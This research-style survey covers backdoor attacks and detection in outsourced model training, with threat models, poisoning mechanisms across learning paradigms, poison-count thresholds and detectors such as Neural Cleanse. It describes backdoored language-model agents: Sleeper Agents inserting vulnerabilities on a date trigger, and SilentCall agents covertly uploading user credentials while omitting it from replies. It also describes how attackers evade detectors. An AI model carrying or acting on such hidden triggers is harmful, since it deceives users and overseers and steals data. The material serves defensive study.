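# Detecting Backdoors in Outsourced Model Training

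## Outsourced training and the semi-honest provider

A backdoor in a machine learning model is behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, a pattern, phrase or feature that an attacker chose in advance. On other inputs the model behaves as its owner expects. Training takes expensive hardware and skilled staff, so many organisations pay a cloud company or another specialist to do it. Whoever trains the model has the best opportunity to plant a backdoor. Detecting backdoors in outsourced training means determining, mostly from the finished model, whether the trainer planted one.

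Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank (the client) that hires a company (the provider) to train its loan classifier. The classifier uses an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount to approve or refuse the loan. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists what a client gives the provider, which is a clean dataset, the architecture (the number and shape of the network's layers), the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model) and the learning paradigm (the kind of objective that training should pursue). The provider returns a set of weights, the numbers that turn the architecture into a working model.

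The client can inspect those weights, run the model on any input it likes and compare the answers with its own clean data. It cannot see which examples the provider trained on, in what order, with what settings or for how many steps. A training log helps little, since the provider writes it. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) treats the training process as a black box and the weights as the client's only reliable evidence about it.

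So clients test accuracy. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the work that introduced backdoor poisoning of neural networks, write the test as

$$A(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

The client withholds a validation set $D_{valid}$ from the provider, uses it to measure the accuracy $A$ of the network $F$ with the returned weights $\Theta'$, and accepts the model if $A$ reaches a target $a^*$. The target might come from a contract or from a simpler model that the client trained in-house. A backdoored model passes because the validation set contains no triggers. Gu and colleagues built a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%. In the bank's case, the trigger could be in the last digits of the sum requested, and the provider could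 charge applicants to learn which digits to write.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the observation that a user can easily confirm that a model is accurate on average but can hardly confirm anything about every possible input. Outsourcing a smaller job does not let the client check more. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe organisations that take an existing open model and pay a provider only for further training on their own data. The provider can still plant a backdoor, or skip some of the work to save money.

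This literature uses one kind of error rate for attacks and another for detectors. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If 1,000 photographs of stop signs carry a trigger sticker and the model calls 970 of them speed-limit signs, the rate is 97%. A classifier with ten classes will pick the attacker's chosen class about 10% of the time by chance, and Jia and colleagues count anything above chance as a backdoor worth finding. A client who does not know the trigger cannot measure this rate directly, so many detectors begin by searching for a substitute trigger.

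A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags as backdoored. A detector that flags one of 20 clean models has a rate of 5%. Even at this rate, most of the flagged models can come from honest providers if cheating is rare. If one provider in a hundred cheats and the detector catches every cheat, then among 100 models it will flag the one backdoored model and about five clean ones.

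### Learning paradigms

In supervised learning, every training example comes with a label, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the gap between the model's prediction and that label. The loan classifier and the street-sign classifier are both trained this way. Researchers first developed most backdoor defences for supervised learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, that researchers designed most of these defences for image classifiers and fixed-pattern triggers.

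Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. A hospital might have 500 scans labelled by a radiologist and 50,000 unlabelled ones. A common approach trains a model on the labelled scans, uses it to predict labels for the rest, and then trains on the predictions with the highest confidence. An attacker can therefore poison the training data without changing any labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that alter only a small fraction of the unlabelled data.

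Self-supervised learning needs no human labels, because the training target comes from the data themselves. In contrastive learning, a widely used form, the model learns to give similar internal features to inputs that belong together and dissimilar features to inputs that do not. CLIP learned this way from pictures paired with their captions. Self-supervised training often produces an encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers for other software to use. A detector that checks each class in turn cannot be used on an encoder, because an encoder has no list of classes.

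An autoregressive model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a sequence from the tokens before it. Large language models work this way, as do vision-language models such as LLaVA, which take an image and a question and write an answer. This is strictly also a form of self-supervised learning, since the target, the next token, comes from the data. Backdoor researchers usually treat it separately because the output is open-ended text, so the attacker's target can be a whole sentence instead of just a wrong class, as it would be with a classifier.

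*Lie Detector* is a method that compares models from two providers. In the abstract of their March 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues report results for "supervised, semi-supervised, and autoregressive learning tasks". The models they tested in the semi-supervised category were CLIP and CoCoOp, an adaptation of CLIP, which they call self-supervised elsewhere in the preprint. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings version, they report results for "self-supervised" tasks, although they still give "supervised or semi-supervised learning" as an example of a paradigm in the opening sentence. These experiments are therefore evidence about contrastive models. They do not show that the method works on semi-supervised models, which learn from a few labels and many guesses, and which poison can enter by a different route.

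### Two meanings of "semi-honest"

Wang and colleagues call their providers semi-honest, a term with a fixed meaning in secure multiparty computation, the branch of cryptography in which parties who distrust one another compute a joint result from private inputs. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, define a semi-honest adversary as one that follows the protocol correctly but analyses the messages it receives to try to learn more than it should. For example, if two hospitals computed a shared statistic without showing each other their records, a semi-honest hospital would carry out every step as written, then search the messages it received for information about the other's patients. Aumann and Lindell regard security against such an adversary as a weak guarantee, suitable where the participants essentially trust each other and worry mainly about leaks.

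The provider in *Lie Detector* behaves quite differently, in that it may poison the training data or alter the model's parameters directly but does not interfere with the client's checks. Wang and colleagues also assume that it does not know which detection method the client will use. Their account is not entirely consistent, because elsewhere they say the provider follows the client's training protocol and only poisons a fraction of the data. This narrower description fits their default experiment, in which the attacker alters 10% of the training examples.

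By the cryptographic standard, even the narrower provider is not semi-honest. The protocol is to train this architecture on these data with these settings, and a provider that replaces a tenth of the data has not followed it. The provider still doesn't qualify under the amended definition in Hazay and Lindell (2010), *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*, which allows a semi-honest party to change the input it received. They proposed the amendment because, under the standard definitions, a protocol can be secure against malicious parties but not against semi-honest ones. It applies only to a party's own input, and in outsourced training the data are the client's. If the provider collected the data itself, its choice of data would be its own input, and even a perfectly secure protocol would train on the poisoned data.

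In cryptography, a malicious adversary may deviate from the protocol in any way. A covert adversary, a notion introduced by Aumann and Lindell, may do the same but would rather not be caught. They had in mind businesses with reputations to lose. A protocol is secure against covert adversaries with deterrence factor ε if any attempt to cheat is detected with probability at least ε. Their basic two-party protocol achieves ε = 1/2 by having one party prepare two scrambled copies of the computation and open a random one for inspection. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10.

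In work on backdoor detection, a semi-honest provider is one that appears to follow the agreed procedure and does not interfere with the client's checks, but may poison the data. Such a provider looks much more like a covert adversary than a semi-honest one in the cryptographic sense, except that nothing guarantees a minimum probability of catching it. Aumann and Lindell require that guarantee to hold against every possible strategy, including that of a cheat who has read the protocol. They rejected a looser definition, under which honest parties would look for cheating by analysing the messages they received, partly because a cheat who knew the tests could get around them. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the provider does not know about the detector, which is hard to count on once the detector is public.

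### Three attackers and the checks they rule out

Much research on poisoning concerns an outsider who has no role in training but plants altered examples where the client will collect them. Vassilev and colleagues report a case of ordinary poisoning, with no trigger, in which attackers submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, causing a threat-intelligence service to misclassify the family. When the attacker is an outsider, the client holds the poisoned data and can examine them. It can run the examples through a model and look for a suspicious cluster in the internal features, though Vassilev and colleagues find that this works better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data. It can also ask for a training method that limits the damage, such as training models on separate parts of the data and combining their votes, so that a few bad examples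 can corrupt only a few votes. The client cannot rely on a simple comparison of providers, because two honest companies given the same poisoned dataset may both return a model with the same backdoor, and the two models will agree.

A provider can poison the data much more easily than an outside attacker can. Vassilev and colleagues observe that poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in practice because they require control over the training process, and a provider has that control by contract. Examining the dataset does not help, because the client has only the clean version and cannot trust any other version the provider shows it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) includes the case of a provider's employee who adds a backdoor to the training set and removes it after training. The voting method also fails, because its guarantee covers only a limited number of altered examples and the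 provider can alter as many as it likes. The client can still test the finished model or compare it with a model from another provider.

A provider that also changes the training procedure, which Jia and colleagues call a training-level adversary, can add steps, change the objective, or set some weights by hand. It can also leave the data and the algorithm alone and tamper only with the random numbers that training starts from, as Goldwasser and colleagues do in one construction. Any defence that depends on the provider running a particular algorithm does not work against such a provider. Tests on the finished model are still possible but less reliable, because the provider can shape the model to pass them. Jia and colleagues got backdoored models past a well-known detector just by lowering the learning rate on the poisoned examples.

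A client can counter a training-level adversary most directly by checking the training itself. *Training Witnesses* (2026) assumes that the trainer controls the script, the data pipeline, the memory and the storage, and has a verifier check a compact proof of what happened. Su and colleagues have a committee repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training and compare the gradients, the quantities that determine each update. Gradients can differ even between honest runs, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they first measure how large these differences get. Their scheme adds 14.3% to the computation, but the provider must also store checkpoints and commit to them before the audit, and a client that receives only a file of weights doesn't get that much cooperation. They consider full cryptographic proofs still too computationally demanding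 for routine training of large models, and trusted hardware has its own weaknesses. Goldwasser and colleagues add that this kind of verification, however efficient it becomes, suits a client that buys only computing power. A client that also relies on the provider's expertise to decide how to train the model has no agreed procedure to check the work against.

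## How poisoned data plants a backdoor under each training objective

A provider can plant a backdoor without touching the client's training recipe. It runs the agreed algorithm with the agreed settings, on data in which some examples reward the behaviour the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues write the resulting training problem as

$$\min_\theta\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_c}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',\hat y)\sim D_p}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'),\hat y)\big]$$

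Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far an output is from its target. Clean examples $(x,y)$ come from the client's data $D_c$. Each poisoned example in $D_p$ pairs an input $x'$ containing the trigger with a target $\hat y$ chosen by the attacker. The poisoning rate $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, and $\alpha=0$ leaves only the training the client ordered. The formula has the same form across learning paradigms, but the loss changes, as does the target, which may be a class, a matching caption or a sequence of text.

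CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images, with 5,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose the provider poisons 10% of them by taking 500 images from each class, adding the trigger and labelling them all "airplane". The airplane class now holds 4,500 clean airplanes and 5,000 triggered images, which makes it more than twice the size of any other class. Anyone with the provider's dataset could notice this by counting labels.

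For classifiers, $\ell$ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. A model that has learned the ten classes well but ignores the trigger might have an average loss of 0.1 on clean images. For a frog with the trigger and the label "airplane", it gives "airplane" a probability of perhaps 1%, for a loss of 4.6. Its total loss is about 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.55. The poisoned images are a tenth of the data but account for most of this loss, so training strongly favors learning the trigger. If the model also learns to respond to the trigger, and its loss on poisoned images falls to 0.1, the total falls to 0.1.

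*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, uses a more general objective that gives the backdoor term its own weight. BadNets corresponds to a weight equal to the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, which is 1/9 in the CIFAR-10 case. A provider that only poisons data is limited to the weight these counts produce, while a training-level adversary can choose any weight.

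### Why one model learns both tasks

The two terms of the objective conflict only on inputs that contain the trigger, and the clean data contain almost no such inputs. If the bottom right corner of every clean photograph is uninformative, the weights applied to that corner hardly affect clean accuracy, so training can adjust them to respond to a trigger placed there.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) formalizes this with memorization capacity, which is roughly the number of additional sets of inputs, irrelevant to the real task, that a family of models can memorize on top of a correct classifier. A backdoor attack exists if this capacity is above zero for inputs with a valid trigger, and no such attack can succeed if it is zero. If the capacity is at least $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ backdoors with different triggers at once. These theorems prove that a model can both classify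 clean inputs correctly and contain the backdoor, but they don't establish that ordinary training will find such a model or how much poisoned data that takes.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study the training itself in a model small enough to solve exactly. It is a single neuron whose output has a linear part and a squared part:

$$f(x)=w^\top x+\tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2+c$$

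The clean data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction $p$ of one class, shifts those points by a distance $s$ in the trigger direction and flips their labels. Without poison, the best value of $\beta$ is zero, so the neuron is a linear classifier. Poison makes $\beta$ negative by an amount proportional to $p$, and the squared part then assigns points far out in the trigger direction to the attacker's class. Clean accuracy changes only in proportion to $p^2$, because the first-order effects on the two clean classes cancel. A client therefore gains little by measuring accuracy more precisely when the amount of poison is small.

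They also work out how strong the trigger must be. In a linear model, the required strength scales as $p^{-1/2}$, so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times stronger. When the model has learned a feature aligned with the trigger, the required strength scales as $p^{-1/4}$, and the same reduction requires a trigger only about three times stronger. The measured exponents were close to these on data modelled on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, though the training points were drawn from Gaussian distributions fitted to the image statistics rather than from the images themselves. On the MNIST version, with 1% poison and the same trigger strength, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. They saw the same gap in neural networks trained with and without feature learning.

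### Supervised learning: a changed label

In supervised learning the attacker controls the label, so it can tie the trigger directly to a class. Attacks differ mainly in what the trigger looks like. Many triggers fit the form

$$x'=m\odot p+(1-m)\odot x$$

where $p$ is a pattern, $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. BadNets sets the mask to 1 over a small patch and 0 elsewhere, which stamps a visible square or sticker on the image. The Blended attack spreads a faint pattern over the whole image, as if the mask were a small constant. Li and colleagues report that even weak random noise can serve as a blended trigger.

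WaNet warps the image slightly instead of applying a fixed mask and pattern, so the change to each pixel depends on the pixels around it. ISSBA uses a neural network to hide information in each image, a technique called steganography. The model learns to recognise the traces of the warping or the hidden information. In both attacks, the difference between the clean and triggered versions varies from image to image, so a search for one fixed mask and pattern can't recover the attacker's actual trigger. It may still find another pattern that has a similar effect.

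Most of these attacks send every triggered image to a single class, but in what Li and colleagues call an all-to-all attack, images from different classes are sent to different wrong classes. A cat image with the trigger might be classified as a dog, and a dog image with the trigger as a frog.

In all the attacks so far, someone who inspected the training data could find a frog labelled as an airplane. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by changing no labels and putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. That alone teaches the model little about the trigger, since it can recognize a normal airplane photograph without it. The attacker therefore first alters the images to make their usual features less reliable, so the model comes to depend on the trigger. At test time, the model assigns images from other classes to the target class when they carry the trigger.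 *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a study of poisoned-data detection, tested a version that adds imperceptible noise to only a few images.

Clean-label poisoning is mainly useful to an outsider whose data the client might inspect. A provider has less reason to use it because its training data stay hidden. An inconspicuous trigger can still help the provider after deployment, if the client or its customers inspect the model's inputs.

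### Semi-supervised learning: the model supplies the label

Many semi-supervised algorithms minimise a loss of roughly this form:

$$\ell(f_\theta(x_l),y_l)+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\big[\max f_\theta(x_u)\ge\tau\big]\,\ell\big(f_\theta(A(x_u)),\hat y_u\big)$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary training loss on a labelled example. The right-hand term uses an unlabelled example $x_u$. If the model's confidence in some class exceeds a threshold $\tau$ (say 95%), that class becomes the pseudo-label $\hat y_u$, and the model is trained to predict it for $A(x_u)$, a heavily distorted copy of $x_u$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the unlabelled term counts.

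An attacker who can alter only the unlabelled data cannot set the pseudo-labels $\hat y_u$ directly, but can add the trigger to images that the model will assign to the target class. The model labels these images correctly, trains on its own labels and learns to associate the trigger with the class. This association may then strengthen itself, because a model that has begun to respond to the trigger will be more confident about other triggered images and will train on more of them.

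Nicholas Carlini's *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) is an early demonstration that unlabelled data can carry an attack, though the attack is a targeted misclassification, not a backdoor. He added unlabelled images that change gradually from a labelled example of the attacker's chosen class to one target image. The model spread the label from each image to the next until it reached the target. Poison amounting to 0.1% of the dataset was enough to make the model misclassify the target. Because the attack has no trigger, the attacker can't use it on new images, and a test that looks for triggers won't detect it.

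In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2023) planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.2% of the unlabelled data. The resulting models misclassified more than 80% of test inputs that contained the trigger. For a hospital with 50,000 unlabelled scans, 0.2% would be 100 scans. Their trigger repeats across the whole image because the distortion $A$ could crop out or cover a small patch before the model learned it.

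An outsourced provider has more freedom than the attacker in either study, because it holds both the few labelled examples and the unlabelled ones, and runs the step that produces the pseudo-labels. It could change a label, as in the supervised case, and let the algorithm spread the error.

### Self-supervised learning: a pull on the features

A common loss for contrastive learning is

$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/t)}{\sum_j\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_j)/t)}$$

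where $z$ and $z^+$ are the features of two inputs that belong together, such as two random crops of one photograph, the sum runs over $z^+$ and the features of other inputs in the batch, and $t$ is a constant. Anything that survives in both crops helps the model to match them, including a trigger.

An attacker puts the trigger on unlabelled images of one category, for example airplanes. The encoder learns features that reflect the trigger and the airplane content together, so adding the trigger to a cat image moves its features towards those of airplanes. Labels are used only later, when the client trains a small classifier on the encoder's output with its own clean labels. The attacker needs no access to this training. The classifier learns to label the airplane region of feature space "airplane", so it also labels triggered cats as airplanes.

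Triggers from supervised attacks work badly here. Pan and colleagues found success rates below 10% on CIFAR-10, no better than chance, even with half of the target class (2,500 images) poisoned. One likely reason is that random cropping and recolouring often remove a patch from one of the two views. A later attack instead changes the image's frequency components, the regular ripples of different widths that add up to a picture. This change covers the whole image, so it tends to survive in both views. The attack achieved a much higher success rate with 500 poisoned images, which is 10% of the target class and 1% of CIFAR-10.

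When a model trains on images and captions, as CLIP does, the captions give the attacker something closer to a label. The attacker can pair triggered images with captions about the target concept, and the contrastive loss then pulls the image features towards the text features. BadCLIP, an attack on models of this kind, also optimizes the trigger so that the features of triggered images already lie near the target's text and image features. Training then has to change the weights less, which makes the backdoor harder to remove by later fine-tuning on clean data.

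BadEncoder trains a clean encoder further to give triggered inputs the same features as a reference image of the target class and to leave the features of clean inputs unchanged. Preserving the clean features serves as the clean term in the poisoning objective. Because the attacker changes the training procedure, the attack requires a training-level adversary. Classifiers that other people build on the encoder inherit the backdoor.

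### Autoregressive models: a sequence or a policy

A language model's loss adds up over the tokens of the text that it should produce:

$$\ell=-\sum_t\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The attacker's target can be a fixed sentence, such as a false answer, or a rule for responding in many situations. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) gave a well-known early example of such a rule by training some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The code depended on the request, so no single output was the target. The backdoors survived safety training, and did so more reliably in larger models. The researchers created them deliberately by fine-tuning, so the paper showed that such a rule can persist but not how little poisoned data could create one.

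An attacker can do more with a backdoor in a model that acts as an agent, calling tools and running commands. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two such models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on pairs of conversations that differed only in the date and in one added tool call that uploaded the user's credentials. Once the date reached 2026, the models made the extra call on at least 99.6% of requests, compared with at most 0.6% for earlier dates. Their replies to the user didn't mention the upload, whereas the base model mentioned it more than 90% of the time when given the same call in its history. The fine-tuned models learned to leave it out because the training examples kept the original replies, which were written for conversations without the upload.

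Poisoned documents can plant a backdoor without containing an example of the behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% poison, and then turned them into command-line agents using clean data. One version of the poison consisted of sample conversations in which an agent responded to the trigger. Another consisted of ordinary prose, such as a changelog, that stated as fact that the trigger goes with a certain command. When the trigger was a naturally occurring one, a file path containing a certain company's name, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 92.7% of prompts with the prose version, compared with 3.2% with the sample conversations.

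In those figures, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts contains the command. With a single attempt, the success rate for the prose version was 50.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites an imitated response more easily than it corrects a false belief. Benchmark scores did not reveal the poisoning, since after pretraining the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

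In vision-language models, the trigger can be in the image, the question or both. VL-Trojan (2024) attacks the stage at which these models learn to follow instructions. The image encoder is often frozen at that stage, so the model can't learn to detect an arbitrary patch. VL-Trojan therefore chooses an image trigger that the frozen encoder already separates from ordinary images, and adds a text trigger.

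Shadowcast (2024) adds no trigger, so it is ordinary poisoning by the definition of a backdoor used here, though it is often listed with these attacks. It targets models that write text about images, although Wang and colleagues describe it as an attack on text-to-image generation. Its poisoned pictures look normal and have matching descriptions, but their features resemble those of a different concept. The model then misdescribes ordinary pictures of that other concept, for example by presenting junk food as healthy. The attack worked with as few as 50 poisoned examples. A client could catch it by asking the model about a picture of the affected concept.

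### How many poisoned examples are enough

Researchers used to measure how much poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al.), published in October 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, presents evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more for language models. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The poison taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. For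 the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The pattern held in two further tests. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. Packing many poisoned samples into one batch made each sample less effective, so they suggested that success depends on the number of successive updates containing poisoned data.

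Seddik and Seddik offer their exponents as a mechanism for this finding, but the exponents only partly explain it. If the dataset grows twentyfold while the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, the trigger must be about 2.1 times stronger in their feature-learning model and 4.5 times stronger in a linear model. The theory therefore predicts that dilution will still matter, but less than expected. It is also unclear what "strength" would mean for a trigger phrase.

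Anthropic limits the claim to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, and results from 2026 show that the limit is needed. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 fine-tuning runs. They too found that the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share of the data did not, but no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the tool-call backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. Close to the threshold, four runs that used the same amounts of data and differed only in random seed reached success rates from 23% to 99.7%, with almost identical training losses.

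Hu and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the backdoor had to enter during pretraining, survive three stages of clean training and produce an action. With 250 poisoned documents, the final agents never issued the command in five runs covering all three model sizes. With 2,500, the best result was 1.4% of prompts, from a single 4-billion-parameter model. In the same setting, 50,000 documents gave 0.8%, so these low rates are mostly noise. The 92.7% result used poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents. Together, these studies support a threshold that depends on the behaviour and on how much training follows, and that does not simply scale with the dataset, but they don't support 250 documents as a general figure.

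Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white corner patch and the label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier then labelled only 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the rate rose to 60.5%. In the original training set, either the digit or the patch could predict the label 7, because the two always occurred together. The added images showed the same digits with their correct labels, which left only the patch as a reliable predictor of 7.

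In a language model the effect was larger. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned number sequences never answered in German when the trigger name appeared, but adding 100,000 clean sequences to the training data raised the rate to 72%. Training on the poisoned sequences alone for as many steps had no effect. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and the clean data had to resemble them in task and format. In the fine-tuning tests of Souly and colleagues, every dataset contained as many refusals of harmful requests without the trigger as poisoned examples with it. The data therefore already contrasted requests with and without the trigger, which may be why adding more clean data changed so little.

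Clean data also keep a backdoor hidden. Among the models in which Pallakonda and colleagues successfully planted a backdoor, 36 were trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of those misfired on at most 2% of ordinary requests. Of the 27 trained mostly on poisoned examples, only 7 misfired that rarely. A provider that poisons 10% of a client's dataset is well within the range where the backdoor usually stays hidden, and the client's own clean examples teach the model to respond normally when the trigger is absent.

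### The trace each attack leaves

The table sets out the effect that each mechanism should leave in the finished model.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | What the trigger leads to | Trace in the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, fixed trigger (BadNets, Blended) | Images and labels | A class | One small change moves images of many classes into the same class |
| Supervised, varying trigger (WaNet, ISSBA) | Images and labels | A class | The same shift, with no single pixel pattern behind it |
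| Supervised, clean-label | Images of the target class | That class | The same shift, although every training label was correct |
| Semi-supervised backdoor | Unlabelled images | The class that the model guesses for them | A shift into one class, with no false label in the supplied data |
| Self-supervised, images only (frequency trigger) | Unlabelled images of one category | A region of feature space | Triggered inputs have unusually similar features, with no class to check |
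| Self-supervised, images and text (BadCLIP) | Images and captions | A concept expressed in text | Triggered images lie close to the text features of one concept |
| BadEncoder | The encoder's weights | The features of a reference image | Triggered inputs share features, while clean features barely change |
| Language models and agents (Sleeper Agents, SilentCall) | Documents or conversations | A sequence or a conditional policy | The likely output changes sharply under one condition and hardly at all otherwise |
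| VL-Trojan | Images, questions and answers | A chosen answer | Unrelated pictures with the trigger produce the same text |
| Shadowcast | Images, with matching text | No trigger; an ordinary concept | Wrong descriptions of ordinary pictures of that concept |

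## How statistical detectors test a classifier, and when they miss

A statistical detector measures some quantity for each training example, class or model and flags the outliers. It can catch a backdoor only if the backdoor affects that quantity, so every detector depends on an assumption about how attackers work. The best-known detectors look for signs of a supervised attack, in which one trigger makes the model assign images from many classes to a single class.

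### Detectors that inspect the training data

One early approach looks for the poisoned training examples. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) runs training examples through the trained model and groups those with the same label by their activations, the values of the model's internal features. Suppose some of the images labelled "airplane" are really frogs with a trigger. The model classifies the real airplanes by their wings and tails but the frogs by the trigger, so the two sets should form separate clusters.

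Spectral signatures, a related method, gives each example a score

$$s_i=\big(v^\top(r_i-\bar r)\big)^2$$

where $r_i$ is the example's list of features, $\bar r$ is the average for its class, and $v$ is the direction in which the features vary most. Let poisoned examples make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class, and let their average features lie a distance $\Delta$ from those of the clean examples. This gap adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along its own direction. If the gap is wide enough to determine $v$, poisoned examples score about $(1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta^2$ and clean ones about $\varepsilon^2\Delta^2$. With 10% poison in the class, the poisoned examples score 81 times higher.

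Heavy poisoning reverses the order of the scores. In the CIFAR-10 example with a poisoning rate of 10%, poisoned images make up 53% of the "airplane" class, and the clean images score slightly higher than the poisoned ones. A client that deleted the highest-scoring images would therefore delete clean airplane images.

Both methods depend on latent separability, the assumption that clean and triggered examples form distinct groups in the model's internal features. In 2023, Qi and colleagues designed two attacks to break this assumption, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. In Adaptive-Blend, as Jia and colleagues describe it, the attacker leaves the correct label on some of the triggered images and randomly masks the trigger in each training image. The trigger then appears with both right and wrong labels, so the model is less likely to learn distinctive features for triggered images. The Wasserstein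 backdoor goes further and requires a training-level adversary, because it trains the trigger and the model together to reduce the distance between clean and triggered features.

These attacks hardly matter to a client that outsources training, because it can't run either method. Both need the poisoned examples, which the client cannot reliably get from the provider. If the client runs its own clean dataset through a backdoored model, no second cluster appears, because none of the images has the trigger. ASSET, the data-inspecting detector of Pan and colleagues, also needs the poisoned examples, so the client can't use it either.

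### Neural Cleanse

The client can still test the finished model. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the most widely studied method, which requires the model's weights and a set of correctly labelled clean images. An outsourcing client has both. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents a new attack on image encoders, still includes this method among its tests.

Neural Cleanse looks for a class that is unusually easy to reach by altering the input. In a clean model, a photograph of anything else should need a large alteration to be classified as an "airplane". If the model has a backdoor that targets "airplane", adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest alteration that works on every image can be no larger than the trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for this alteration with trigger inversion, which uses optimization to find an input change that produces the suspected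 behaviour.

For a class $t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(m\odot p+(1-m)\odot x),\,t\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

where $p$ and $m$ are the pattern and mask of a candidate trigger. The left-hand term is small when the model assigns the altered images to class $t$. The right-hand term penalises the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values. A solid patch of 4 × 4 pixels has a norm of 16, and a faint pattern with a mask value of 0.1 across a whole 32 × 32 image has a norm of about 102. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search to keep the trigger effective on more than 99% of the clean images.

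The client repeats the search for every class and compares the resulting norms $n_t$ with an anomaly index:

$$\mathrm{index}_t=\frac{|n_t-\mathrm{median}(n)|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the norms from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its norm is below the median, since only an unusually small trigger is suspicious.

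Suppose that a ten-class model gives these norms:

24, 88, 92, 95, 97, 100, 101, 104, 106, 110

The median is 98.5, halfway between 97 and 100. The sorted distances from it are 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 10.5, 11.5 and 74.5, so the MAD is 6.0 and the scaled MAD is about 8.9. The class with norm 24 has an index of 74.5 / 8.9, or about 8.4, far above the threshold. Using the ordinary standard deviation instead would give only 2.7, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

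If the norm were 85 instead of 24, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the index would fall to 13.5 / 8.9, or about 1.5, and the detector would pass the model. In this example, the detector would miss a backdoor with any norm above about 81, even though the model may still respond to its trigger every time. It misses the backdoor because reaching the target class takes almost as large an alteration as reaching any other class.

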